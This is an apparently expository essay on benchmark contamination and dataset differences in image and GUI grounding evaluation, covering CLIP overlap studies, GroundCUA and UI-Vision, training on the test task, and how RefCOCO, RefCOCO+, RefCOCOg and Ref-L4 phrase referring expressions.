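A near-duplicate might be a cropped copy of a photograph, or the same program window with a different file open. Perceptual hashes catch some of these. For the rest, evaluators use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and search for the training images whose embeddings are closest to that of each test image. Any similarity threshold they choose will miss some copies and flag some images that merely look alike, so they have to inspect pairs near the threshold by hand.

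CLIP's developers report a check of this kind in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They ran a duplicate detector on 35 evaluation datasets and divided each into an overlapping part, with close matches in CLIP's training data, and a clean part without them. They found no overlap in nine datasets. The median overlap was 2.2% and the largest was 21.5%. They then subtracted CLIP's accuracy on the clean part from its accuracy on the whole dataset. If p is the overlapping share, simple arithmetic gives:

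acc_all − acc_clean = p × (acc_overlap − acc_clean)

On Birdsnap, a dataset of bird species, 12.1% of the test images overlapped with CLIP's training data. Including them raised accuracy by 0.6 points, the largest difference for any dataset tested. CLIP was therefore about 5 points more accurate on the overlapping images than on the others (0.6 / 0.121). At the median overlap of 2.2%, even a 20-point advantage on the overlapping images would raise overall accuracy by less than half a point. Few datasets had a difference of more than 0.1 points.

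Country211, which tests whether a model can identify where a photograph was taken, had the largest overlap, but the difference was only 0.2 points. CLIP's developers found that the training captions for the copied photographs often did not mention the location. Having seen an image helps less if the accompanying text doesn't contain the answer. The same applies to grounding when a training set contains a test photograph but no boxes.

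The developers acknowledge that they could not measure how many copies the detector missed among 400 million training images, and that the overlapping and clean parts may differ in difficulty. In the video dataset Kinetics-700, for example, many of the supposed duplicates were black frames between scenes, so CLIP did about 20 points worse on the overlapping part. Training images that resemble the test set may also help a model on all the test items, including those in the clean part, and the subtraction cannot detect this.

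### Retraining without the similar images

Researchers have to remove the similar images and retrain a model to find out what it would have scored without them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this in 2023 with CLIP models trained on LAION, the public web collection. They focused on test sets designed to differ from ImageNet in style, such as ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of ImageNet's classes.

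The researchers found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION, while only 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model's accuracy rose with the sketches' similarity to LAION images, from about 35% on those with no close match to as high as 69% on those with a duplicate. But this correlation could have another cause, since common objects may be both easier to recognise and more likely to have many sketches online.

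The researchers therefore made LAION no more similar to the test set than ImageNet is. They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between their CLIP embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. For a test image t and a training set D, the similarity of the nearest training image is:

s(t, D) = max cos(t, x), over all images x in D

For each test image, the researchers found the ImageNet training image with the highest cosine similarity to it, then removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. If the closest ImageNet photograph to a test sketch of a violin had a similarity of 0.60, they would remove every LAION image with a similarity above 0.60 to that sketch, which would probably include many other violin sketches. They also added ImageNet's training images to LAION, so that the closest match for each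 test image was equally similar in both training sets.

The experiments started from a version of LAION with about 200 million images, from which internal duplicates had been removed. Each row of the table describes a CLIP model trained from scratch, and the last four columns give its zero-shot accuracy. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions.

| Test sets used for matching | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
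|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| Six ImageNet-style test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

Removing about 4% of the training images lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5.4 points and had almost no effect on ImageNet or ObjectNet. Near-duplicates would explain only a small part of that drop. If 3.1% of the sketches had duplicates and the model was 20 points more accurate on those, the duplicates would have raised overall accuracy by only about 0.6 points. So the images that helped included many that a search for copies would have missed.

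Even so, most of CLIP's advantage remained. The retrained CLIP scored 44.8% on the sketches, while a model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be expected to score about 14%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that high similarity between training and test images cannot explain most of CLIP's performance on these benchmarks.

That conclusion is easy to overstate, because their procedure removed sketches that closely resembled the test images but left sketches of other things in the training data. A model could still learn what sketches look like from drawings of cats, learn what dogs look like from photographs, and combine the two to recognise a drawing of a dog. That would be generalisation, but not to an unseen visual style. The researchers say they did not try to remove every sketch because they would have needed a nearly perfect way to identify them, and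 it is unclear whether tattoos or small drawings on objects in photographs count as sketches.

### The same style and subject matter

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues addressed that problem in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They sorted LAION images by style, separating natural photographs from renditions such as drawings and paintings, and trained CLIP models on the photographs alone. This time they found that a significant part of CLIP's performance on renditions came from having seen renditions in training. They argue that training on web-scale data creates an illusion of generalisation to new styles.

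The two studies are compatible. Training images that closely match particular test images explain a small part of CLIP's performance, while other training images in the same style explain much more. An evaluator who has ruled out near-duplicates can conclude that the model did not simply recall the test images. To conclude that it can handle a new visual domain, the evaluator also needs to know that the domain was absent from training, which is rarely the case for a model trained on web data.

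Subject matter can be familiar in the same way. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often the concepts named in evaluation datasets appeared in five training collections, and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency:

performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(frequency)

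Here a and b are constants fitted to the results. If b were 8 points, a model would gain 8 points on a concept when its training examples increased from 100 to 1,000, but would need 10,000 examples to gain another 8. The trend persisted when the researchers controlled for the similarity of individual training and test images. A concept can therefore be well represented in the training data even if no test image has a close match there.

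For grounding, an evaluator with access to the training data can count how often each object or icon type in the benchmark appears in that data. Accuracy can then be reported separately for rare and common ones, because an average over mostly common objects reveals little about accuracy on rare ones.

### The same applications

For computer screens, the obvious way to divide subject matter is by application. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) built GroundCUA, a training set of 56,000 desktop screenshots from 87 open-source applications. They took all but four of these applications from UI-Vision, a GUI grounding benchmark, so they label UI-Vision in-domain for their GroundNext models and treat four other benchmarks as out-of-domain. They tried to minimise overlap, but warn that "perfect separation isn't always possible", because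 annotations differ and desktop software is repetitive.

The label greatly affects the ranking. The table compares GroundNext-7B with the two 7-billion-parameter models closest to it on the five-benchmark average.

| Model | Average on the four out-of-domain benchmarks | UI-Vision | Average on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroundNext-7B | 73.0% | 60.3% | 70.5% |
| GTA1-7B | 72.4% | 25.7% | 63.1% |
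| InfiGUI-G1-7B | 71.5% | 26.1% | 62.4% |

GroundNext leads by 0.6 points on the four out-of-domain benchmarks, and by 7.4 points when UI-Vision is added. Nearly all of the larger lead comes from UI-Vision, the benchmark that shares GroundNext's applications, so the five-benchmark average alone overstates how much better GroundNext is at grounding in general.

Familiar applications may not fully explain the UI-Vision result. In a smaller experiment, Feizi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 100,000 GroundCUA instructions that described elements by their function. It scored 27.6% on UI-Vision and averaged 63.9% on the other four benchmarks. With the full training set of 700,000 instructions, the same base model's UI-Vision score rose to 58.2%, but its average on the others rose only to 68.4%. We would expect such uneven gains, 31 points on UI-Vision and 4.5 on the others,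 if the larger training set included more of UI-Vision's own screens, or close copies of them. The two training sets also differed in their mix of instruction types, so the uneven gains justify looking for copies but don't prove that they exist.

Xie, Tian and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in a later paper, *GroundGUI*, which states that GroundCUA contains many images from UI-Vision. They therefore left out the UI-Vision scores when they compared GroundCUA with other training sets. They also used 12,000 GroundCUA examples in the final stage of training their own model, GroundGUI-8B, after excluding screenshots identical to those in UI-Vision.

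Removing identical screenshots deals with the clearest form of contamination, but the training and test data still share applications, and probably many buttons and menus. When Feizi and colleagues removed repeated elements from GroundCUA by comparing their labels and perceptual hashes, the number of annotated elements fell from more than 3.5 million to about 900,000. A toolbar looks much the same in hundreds of screenshots, so a model can have seen a test button many times without having seen the test screenshot.

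The final training stage raised GroundGUI-8B from 34.3% to 38.3% on UI-Vision. Its gains on the other four benchmarks were smaller, between 0.5 and 2.3 points. Familiar applications could explain the difference, though UI-Vision also left more room for improvement. The 4 points moved GroundGUI-8B above the much larger UI-Venus-72B, which scored 36.8%. But GroundGUI-8B's base model scored only 17.5%, so most of the total improvement came before any training on GroundCUA examples.

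| Training data and benchmark | What they are known to share | How the researchers handled it |
|---|---|---|
| JEDI and OSWorld-G | Screenshots from agent runs in OSWorld | Released both datasets, which allows others to compare them |
| GroundCUA and UI-Vision | Most applications, and many images according to *GroundGUI* | Labelled UI-Vision in-domain and also reported averages without it |
| GroundGUI's final training stage and UI-Vision | Applications | Removed identical screenshots |

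Filtering removes some of the overlap with the training data and lets researchers keep using the benchmark, while labels help readers interpret any overlap that remains. Evaluators can do both, and can also report results separately for applications that were in the training data and those that were not.

That last step requires judgement about what counts as the same application. Feizi and colleagues call OSWorld-G out-of-domain, but LibreOffice Calc appears in both OSWorld-G and GroundCUA. Even a program missing from the training list may have familiar menus and icons, because similar programs share designs. GroundNext did well on icons in the office category of ScreenSpot-Pro, and the researchers suggest that training on open-source office software such as LibreOffice helped.

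### The same task format

A model can also have an advantage because it was trained on the kind of question in the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, and they do not regard it as misconduct. Developers reasonably include multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems in training if they want a model to be good at them. It becomes a problem when people compare two models that have had different amounts of this training.

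In one study, language models released after November 2023 did better than earlier models trained with the same amount of computation on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same set of task-relevant examples. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' advantage largely disappeared.

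The same adjustment changed comparisons between model families. Qwen 1.5 models had appeared to be far ahead of Pythia and Llama 2 models trained with similar amounts of computation. Qwen's developers had included instruction data in its training, while Pythia's training data probably contained little that resembled the tests. After all the models received equal training on material like the tests, the families performed similarly for the computation used, so the original ranking had partly measured how much of this training each family had already received.

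The researchers also varied the question format on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Evaluators often score these by checking which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. In that format, newer models had no clear advantage. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice in the style of MMLU, the advantage appeared. Both versions required the same knowledge, so familiarity with multiple choice is a likely explanation.

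A model must know the conventions of GUI grounding, which are to return coordinates on a particular scale and in a particular format. Feizi and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 33.9% on MMBench-GUI, a benchmark covering several operating systems, and 67.7% when run in its agent mode. On UI-Vision, the same change raised its score from 0.9% to 16.5%. The model's parameters had not changed, so a failure to recognise buttons cannot fully explain its lower scores. Someone who trained the model on GUI data and compared the result with those lower scores would credit the training with improvements that a change of mode could also produce.

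Another experiment by Feizi and colleagues resembles the equal-practice remedy, although they designed it for a different purpose. They trained five copies of one model, each on a different GUI dataset, and then trained every copy further on the same 10,000 GroundCUA examples. The copy that had started with GroundCUA improved least. They take this as a sign that this copy had already learned most of what it needed from GroundCUA. Part of the original gap may also have reflected the other copies' lack of practice with GroundCUA's kind of instruction.

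To apply the remedy to a benchmark without a training split, an evaluator must find practice examples elsewhere and fine-tune every model on them in the same way. The examples should use the benchmark's format but none of its screens or, if the claim is about new software, none of its applications. Scores after fine-tuning no longer describe the models as released, so it makes sense to report scores from before it too. The scores before fine-tuning matter to someone who wants to use a model immediately, and the scores after it give a fairer comparison of what the models can learn to do.

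### When the training data is secret

Most of these checks require access to the training data, which many developers do not provide. For example, Xie, Deng and colleagues compare JEDI with UI-TARS, whose training data is unpublished, and with OpenAI's Operator, for which neither the data nor the model is public. Results for such models can appear in the same table as results for open models, even though outsiders cannot check them in the same way.

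Dates are the most reliable evidence. If annotators captured a benchmark's screens after a model's developers had finished collecting training data, the model cannot have trained on those items. CLIP's developers could rule out overlap with two of their evaluation datasets for this reason. The evaluator must use a fixed version of the model and know the cut-off for every stage of its training, including fine-tuning. A late date does not show that the applications are new to the model, since a recent screenshot may show a program that has barely changed in ten years.

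An evaluator can also write new test items by following the original procedure and compare scores on the old and new ones. A drop alone is ambiguous, because the new items may be harder. The comparison is more informative if it includes models whose training data is open and known not to contain the old items. If those models lose 3 points on the new items and a model with undisclosed training data loses 12, the extra 9-point drop is evidence that the latter had an advantage on the old ones. That advantage might come from training on the old items themselves or on other data that resembles them.

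For GUI grounding, the evaluator can edit the test screens. If the evaluator moves a settings button from the lower left of a screenshot to the upper right, a model that finds the button from its appearance should click on the new position. Repeated clicks on the old position would suggest that the model has memorised the screenshot. The evaluator should choose elements without a conventional place, because a model may look for a close button in a corner even on a screen that was not in its training data.

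Searching public web collections such as LAION for the test images can show that a web-trained model could have seen them. Finding no matches is weaker evidence that it had not, since a private training set may contain images that the public collections lack.

Open datasets can also depend on models with secret training data. Xie, Tian and colleagues released ScreenRef, the main training set for GroundGUI. They used GPT-5.5 to write many of its instructions, and Qwen3.7-Plus and Claude Opus 5 to locate the targets. If any of those models had learned from a benchmark, the labels it produced could pass some of that knowledge to a model trained on ScreenRef. This would be less direct than training on the test items, and searching ScreenRef for copied screenshots would not reveal it.

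If none of these checks is possible, the evaluator can still report the score, but should describe the model's exposure as unknown. Calling the result zero-shot would imply that someone had established what the model was trained on.

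## Comparing how datasets phrase referring expressions

How people describe an object depends on who will read the description, how much time they have and which words they may use. Dataset builders set these conditions, so a model trained on one dataset learns a particular style of phrasing. If it does worse on another dataset, the cause may be unfamiliar phrasing, unfamiliar pictures or both. RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg help separate these causes because they differ in phrasing but all use photographs from COCO.

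### Where the RefCOCO wording came from

*ReferItGame* (Kazemzadeh, Ordonez and colleagues, 2014) describes an online game for two players. The first player sees a photograph with one object outlined and types a phrase for it. The second sees the phrase and the photograph without the outline, and clicks on the object. If the click is right, both players score points and swap roles. A timer encourages quick writing, so players have little reason to write more than their partner needs. In the first dataset from this game, often called ReferIt, half of the expressions included no attribute besides the object's name, 41% included one and 9% included two.

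*Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (Yu, Poirson and colleagues, 2016) describes RefCOCO and RefCOCO+, which came from the same game, played on COCO photographs with at least two objects of the same category. Players could use any words for RefCOCO but no location words for RefCOCO+, because the researchers wanted descriptions based purely on appearance.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote RefCOCOg's expressions without a partner or a time limit. Other workers checked each expression by clicking on the object they thought it described, and if the click missed, the researchers collected another expression. Yu and colleagues think this procedure is the most likely reason RefCOCOg's expressions are longer and often form whole sentences.

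The table shows how the three datasets describe the same giraffe, which stands with two others. The mean lengths, measured on the validation and test sets, come from *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024).

| Dataset | Expressions for the same giraffe | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | "giraffe on left"; "first giraffe on left" | 3.6 |
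| RefCOCO+ | "giraffe with lowered head"; "giraffe head down" | 3.6 |
| RefCOCOg | "an adult giraffe scratching its back with its horn"; "giraffe hugging another giraffe" | 8.4 |

The datasets differ in their images as well as their wording. RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ average 3.9 objects of the same type per image, compared with 1.63 for RefCOCOg, which allows at most four. A system tested on RefCOCO therefore usually has to rule out more distractors than one tested on RefCOCOg, and it has to do so from a shorter expression.

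### New wording on old photographs

Chen, Wei and colleagues built the Ref-L4 benchmark because leading models were scoring above 90% on RefCOCO. Its 45,341 expressions average 24.2 words, and the longest has 117. One begins "The pale green rectangular eraser features a depiction of a bear" and then describes the lettering, the wrapper, the desk and the eraser's position in the picture.

GPT-4V drafted these descriptions. The researchers circled each object in red and asked the model to describe its colour, size, position and surroundings. People then corrected the drafts and checked that each one fitted only the circled object. GPT-4 wrote alternative versions, which people also reviewed. The long expressions therefore reflect what a language model produces when asked for detail, and a person who wanted the eraser would probably say much less.

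About three quarters of the objects in Ref-L4 (14,186 of 18,653) come from the validation and test sets of the three RefCOCO datasets, after the researchers removed items with faulty labels. The other 4,467 come from Objects365, an object-detection dataset with more categories and larger, more crowded photographs. Ref-L4 therefore consists largely of new expressions for existing photographs, which a model may already have seen in training.

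CogVLM-Grounding, the best of the 24 models tested, scored 81.7% on Ref-L4, compared with 94.6% on the corrected version of RefCOCO. Longer descriptions probably don't explain all of the drop. Six of the leading models did better on the COCO photographs in Ref-L4 than on Objects365 photographs of the same object categories, and worst on categories that COCO lacks. GPT-4V drafted the descriptions in all three groups, so a difference in phrasing is unlikely to explain this pattern. Chen, Wei and colleagues suggest that most of the models had been trained on RefCOCO data but on few images from Objects365.

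Ref-L4 allows a cleaner test of wording. For the objects that came from RefCOCO, an evaluator can score a model on the same photographs and boxes twice, once with the RefCOCO players' short phrases and once with Ref-L4's long descriptions. Ref-L4's own results for the COCO photographs are averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, so they are not comparable with the usual RefCOCO scores at 0.5.

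### Why Kosmos-2 did worse on the short phrases

Kosmos-2 is a language model that accepts images and can answer with bounding boxes. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *KOSMOS-2*, tested it on the RefCOCO datasets without training on them. The table compares its accuracy on the validation sets with that of three earlier models fine-tuned for the task.

| Model | Fine-tuned for the task | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
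|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | No | 52.3% | 45.5% | 60.6% |
| UNITER | Yes | 81.4% | 75.9% | 74.9% |
| MDETR | Yes | 87.5% | 81.1% | 83.4% |
| FIBER | Yes | 90.7% | 85.7% | 87.1% |

Peng and colleagues attribute Kosmos-2's lower scores on RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ to the short phrases that players used, such as "left bottom". Results from the other three models partly support this. All three scored highest on RefCOCO, so its phrases are not especially hard for a model trained on them. Kosmos-2's lower scores probably come from a mismatch between these phrases and its training data.

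Expression length alone doesn't describe that mismatch well. Kosmos-2 learned grounding from GRIT, a set of 91 million web images whose expressions average 4.7 words, which is closer to RefCOCO's 3.6 than to RefCOCOg's 8.4. Phrases like "left bottom" also cannot explain why Kosmos-2 scores lower on RefCOCO+ than on the other two, because RefCOCO+ has no location words.

The way GRIT was made suggests two other explanations. Its builders took phrases such as "a dog in a field of flowers" from image captions and used an existing grounding model to draw the boxes. RefCOCOg's expressions resemble captions, as Qiao and colleagues point out, so they may have been closer to Kosmos-2's training data. Caption writers also don't need to distinguish the dog from other dogs, so Kosmos-2 may have had little training in ruling out distractors, which are more common in RefCOCO and RefCOCO+. To choose between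 these explanations, an evaluator could group the test items by length and by number of distractors, and see which grouping separates Kosmos-2's successes from its failures.

Kosmos-2's result on Ref-L4 is also evidence that short phrases were not the main problem. Long descriptions should otherwise have helped, yet the model scored 48.5%, the third-lowest result of the 24 models. Object size complicates the comparison, though, because Kosmos-2 found 69.3% of the large objects and only 24.2% of the small ones. It reduces every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which may leave a small object in a large photograph only a few pixels wide.

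### Changing the wording, then the objects as well

Liu, Ge and colleagues (2023) tested transfer between datasets more systematically in *Towards Generalizable Referring Image Segmentation via Target Prompt and Visual Coherence*. The task, referring image segmentation, is to mark the exact pixels of an object instead of drawing a box around it. Transfer among the RefCOCO datasets changes the wording while the kind of photograph and the object categories stay the same. Transfer to or from ReferIt also changes the photographs and the objects. ReferIt has 238 categories, including sky and grass, compared with COCO's 80.

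They report both the average IoU per item and overall IoU, which adds up the pixels from the whole test set before dividing:

oIoU = Σ area(Pᵢ ∩ Tᵢ) / Σ area(Pᵢ ∪ Tᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is the predicted region for test item i and Tᵢ is the true one. Large objects count for more than small ones in overall IoU. Suppose a system's prediction for a large object has an intersection of 9,000 pixels with the true region and a union of 10,000, and its prediction for a small object misses completely, with a union of 200 pixels. The overall IoU is 9,000 / 10,200, or 0.88, while the average of the two IoUs is 0.45.

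The table gives the overall IoU, in per cent, of LAVT, an existing segmentation model. Each row is for a separately trained copy. All scores are on validation sets except those in the last column.

| Trained on | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg | ReferIt | ReferIt, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 72.73 | 56.86 | 59.76 | 21.22 | 35.35 |
| RefCOCO+ | 61.01 | 62.14 | 59.06 | 17.80 | 29.46 |
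| RefCOCOg | 65.20 | 53.88 | 62.09 | 17.89 | 29.09 |
| ReferIt | 52.93 | 37.20 | 39.94 | 74.60 | 71.94 |

Liu and colleagues draw attention to the first row, where the score falls by almost 16 points between RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ although the images and categories are alike. That comparison overstates how much transfer lowers the score. Even the model trained on RefCOCO+ reaches only 62.14 there, which is 5.3 points above the model trained on RefCOCO, and the rest of the drop occurs because RefCOCO+ is harder.

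In the other direction, the copy trained on RefCOCO+ scores 61.01 on RefCOCO, 11.7 points below the 72.73 scored by the copy trained on RefCOCO. Comparing scores along a row hides this loss, because the RefCOCO+ copy scores only 1.13 points higher on its own dataset (62.14). RefCOCO+ bans location words, so a model trained on it gets no examples of phrases like "giraffe on left". RefCOCO's players could describe both location and appearance, which may be why the loss from RefCOCO to RefCOCO+ is smaller.

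Losses are much larger when the objects change too. The RefCOCO copy is 53 points behind the ReferIt copy on ReferIt's validation set and 37 points behind on its test set. Both datasets consist of short phrases from the same game, so wording is unlikely to be the main reason. The RefCOCO copy's scores on the two ReferIt splits also differ by 14 points, so it is risky to rely on one split.

The researchers' attempts to improve LAVT provide further evidence about the causes. They identified the main noun in each expression and added a sentence such as "It is a giraffe". They also changed the visual part of the model to help it mark whole objects. They trained these versions on RefCOCOg and measured the average IoU per item on the other validation sets. The added sentence raised the score by 2.8 points on RefCOCO and 3.5 on RefCOCO+, but only 0.7 on ReferIt. The visual changes then added 1.6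 points on each of the first two and 3.0 on ReferIt. The added sentence therefore helped more on RefCOCO and RefCOCO+, which differ from RefCOCOg mainly in wording, while the visual changes helped more on ReferIt, where the objects differ too.

In transfers that involve RefCOCOg, a model may also be tested on photographs it saw in training. The dataset's usual splits do not match those of the other two, so a RefCOCOg training photograph can be a RefCOCO test photograph. Chen, Tsai and Yang (2021) made a new split of RefCOCOg to avoid this when they trained on all three datasets together in *Understanding Synonymous Referring Expressions via Contrastive Features*. Liu, Ge and colleagues do not describe doing this, so some of their RefCOCOg results may be better because the model had already seen the photographs.

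### Does transfer among the RefCOCO datasets show general ability?

In *Spatio-Semantic Expert Routing Architecture with Mixture-of-Experts for Referring Image Segmentation*, Dalaq and Behzad (2026) trained a segmentation model called SERA on each RefCOCO dataset and applied it to the other two. They draw the strong conclusion that what SERA learned about connecting language and images transfers "beyond dataset-specific patterns".

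Dalaq and Behzad report that SERA found objects in RefCOCO with reasonable reliability after training on RefCOCO+, without practice on location-based expressions. Their evidence is a set of example images with SERA's predictions drawn on top and the IoU printed underneath. Such examples can show that success is possible on expressions from another dataset, but measuring how often it happens would take average scores over the full test sets. LAVT could also have produced many good examples of the same transfer, since it scored 61.01, but that score was 11.7 points below that of the copy trained on RefCOCO.

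Full scores would support a claim about wording, such as that a model trained on short phrases can also follow longer ones. They would provide little evidence about whether a model relies on patterns that the three datasets share. All three use COCO's photographs, categories and object outlines, so a model that depends on the style of COCO photographs can do well on all of them. Dalaq and Behzad say the transfer involves changes in scenes and annotation protocols, but those changes are small compared with a move to ReferIt.

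A small test by Liu, Ge and colleagues gives another reason for caution. They wrote 497 expressions for 105 images from GraspNet, a robot grasping dataset, using a vision-language model for the first drafts. LAVT's average IoU on this test was 35.2% to 37.4% after training on one of the RefCOCO datasets, and 38.5% after training on ReferIt. The ReferIt-trained model had scored lowest on RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg. With so few expressions, its small lead on GraspNet may be due to chance, but its large disadvantage on the RefCOCO datasets certainly did not carry over.

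### Transfer to computer-written expressions

Chen, Tsai and Yang tested transfer from the RefCOCO datasets to Ref-Reasoning, which has different photographs and wording. A program generated Ref-Reasoning's 791,956 expressions from scene graphs, which list the objects in a picture and the relations between them. The table groups accuracy by the number of objects involved.

| Model | Trained on | One object | Two objects | Three objects |
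|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Ref-Reasoning | 76.43% | 57.37% | 50.79% |
| Baseline | RefCOCOg | 50.26% | 31.41% | 26.16% |
| Baseline | All three RefCOCO datasets | 54.56% | 33.11% | 28.46% |
| Full model | RefCOCOg | 53.49% | 33.61% | 28.09% |
| Full model | All three RefCOCO datasets | 57.96% | 36.82% | 32.61% |

The full model has an extra training objective, which teaches it to treat different descriptions of the same object as similar and descriptions of different objects as dissimilar. With all three datasets, this added between 3.4 and 4.2 points to the baseline.

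The full model's accuracy falls from 58% to 33% when expressions involve several objects (last row), but the reference model's accuracy falls by almost exactly as much. Multi-object expressions are therefore hard even for a model that has trained on them, and the drop doesn't by itself show that transfer breaks down. The full model is 18 to 21 points behind the reference model in every column. In relative terms it falls further behind, from 76% of the reference score with one object to 64% with two or three.

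Adding RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ to the training data improved both models on Ref-Reasoning. All three training datasets use COCO photographs, so the gain probably came more from varied phrasing than from new kinds of picture. However, the baseline's accuracy on RefCOCO's validation set was lower when it trained on all three datasets (75.2%) than when it trained on RefCOCO alone (77.0%), so a developer who looked only at that result would have rejected the training data that transferred better.

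### Templates and people describing the same rooms

The Sr3D and Nr3D datasets describe the same set of three-dimensional room scans, which makes their wording easier to compare. A program produced the sentences in Sr3D by filling in templates, while people wrote those in Nr3D. The human-written descriptions can be harder to predict, and some call a chair "comfy" or give directions by the hours on a clock face.

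In *IRef-VLA*, Zhang, Zantout and colleagues (2025) tested two models on both Sr3D and Nr3D. After training on Sr3D, MVT identified the right object for 59% of Sr3D's sentences and 31.8% of Nr3D's. A stronger model, 3D-VisTA, scored 75.7% and 46%. The scans were of the same kind, so unfamiliar rooms probably don't explain drops of almost 30 points. Some of the drop still comes from Nr3D being difficult, since even GPS, a model trained on much more data, reached only 64.9% on it, 19 points above 3D-VisTA.

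The researchers' own template sentences for the same scans never depend on where the viewer stands. "The chair closest to the door" is true from anywhere in the room, but "the chair to the left of the desk" may not be. When trained on these sentences instead of Sr3D, MVT scored 2.1 points lower on Nr3D and 3D-VisTA scored 4.2 points lower. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to viewpoint-dependent sentences, which both Sr3D and Nr3D contain. Adding thousands of rooms to the training data raised 3D-VisTA's score from 41.8% to 44.9%, still just below the 46% it reached with Sr3D. For this model, leaving out viewpoint-dependent phrases may have mattered as much as adding thousands of rooms.

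### How to profile two datasets

Before comparing scores, an evaluator can measure how expressions are phrased in the source and target datasets. The evaluator first draws a random sample of the same size from each, with one expression per object so that objects with many descriptions do not dominate. A sample of 400 gives a margin of error of at most about 5 percentage points for any proportion. The evaluator then records six features for both samples.

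| Feature | What to measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Mean, median and range of words per expression | "lady" has one word |
| Vocabulary | Share of the target's words that never occur in the source | "recessed" may be missing from a set of game phrases |
| Location words | Share of expressions that give a position in the picture | "far left person" |
| Relations | Share that locate the object by means of another object | "the ball to left of the man" |
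| Negation | Share with "not", "no", "without" or similar | "the cup without a handle" |
| Distractors | Other objects of the target's category in the image | Two, for one giraffe among three |

Length and vocabulary are easy to compute, but published vocabulary figures can mislead. Ref-L4 has 22,813 different words and RefCOCO's validation and test sets have 3,525, but Ref-L4 also contains about 14 times as much text, and longer texts nearly always contain more different words. Counting rules also vary. Qiao and colleagues list 2,890 words for RefCOCO, fewer than the 3,525 that Chen, Wei and colleagues found in its validation and test sets alone. The evaluator should therefore cut both samples to the same number of words and count the different words in each with the same program.

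Location words and relations need more care, because "left" can belong to either. Kazemzadeh and colleagues separated them with a program that parses each expression and sorts its parts into seven types: the object's name, its colour, its size, its position in the picture, its relation to another object, that other object, and anything else. The program was right 91% of the time on 4,500 expressions that a person had also analysed. It was designed for short game phrases, so anyone using it on sentences like Ref-L4's should check a sample by hand.

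Negation may be rare, but it deserves its own entry because missing it can reverse the answer. A system that only matches words to objects could choose a cup with a handle when asked for "the cup without a handle".

An evaluator counting distractors has to decide whether to include the target. RefCOCOg's average of 1.63 same-type objects must exclude the target, because the dataset uses images with at least two such objects. Another dataset's average may include it.

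The objects also affect the wording. Kazemzadeh and colleagues found that people use colour words more often for cars than for mountains, so a dataset of street scenes will contain more colour words than one of landscapes even if the same people describe both. Comparing only the categories that both datasets contain reduces this problem.

An evaluator can use a profile to see which comparisons are informative. RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ have expressions of similar length, similar photographs and similar numbers of distractors, so the main known difference between them is that RefCOCO+ bans location words. RefCOCO and RefCOCOg differ in expression length, sentence structure and distractors, so a gap between their scores has several possible explanations.

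For computer screens, the comparison should also record how the instruction refers to its target. An instruction may quote the text on a button, describe an icon or state what the user wants to achieve. ScreenSpot's "View the new album of Jony J" states a goal, and the right place to click might be a picture of the album cover with none of those words on it. A model trained mainly on instructions that quote button labels could miss it, even if it was trained on many screens from the same application.

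## Checking whether the model needed the expression

A model can find the right object without understanding much of the expression. The target may be the largest thing in the photograph, so a model would pick it given almost any phrase. If the target has only one distractor, a model that recognises the noun and guesses will be right half the time. An expression may also contain more detail than it needs. If only one bus in a street is red, a model can find "the red double-decker bus with an advert on its side, parked by the kiosk" from "red" and "bus" alone. In *Ref-Adv*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this a grounding shortcut. Such shortcuts can make long expressions easier than short ones, so length is a poor guide to how much understanding a test item requires.

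Evaluators look for shortcuts by removing or damaging the expression and measuring how far accuracy falls.

### What researchers found in 2018 and 2020

*Visual Referring Expression Recognition* (Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2018) studied two models, CMN and CNN+LSTM-MIL, on RefCOCOg. The models received boxes around the objects in each photograph and had to choose one. The researchers altered the expressions in both the training and test data, and retrained the models after each change.

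| What the model received | CMN | CNN+LSTM-MIL |
|---|---|---|
| Full expression | 70.5% | 68.4% |
| Words in random order | 67.5% | 63.0% |
| Nouns and adjectives only | 68.7% | 64.4% |
| Nouns only | 64.2% | 59.7% |
| No expression | 41.1% | Not tested |

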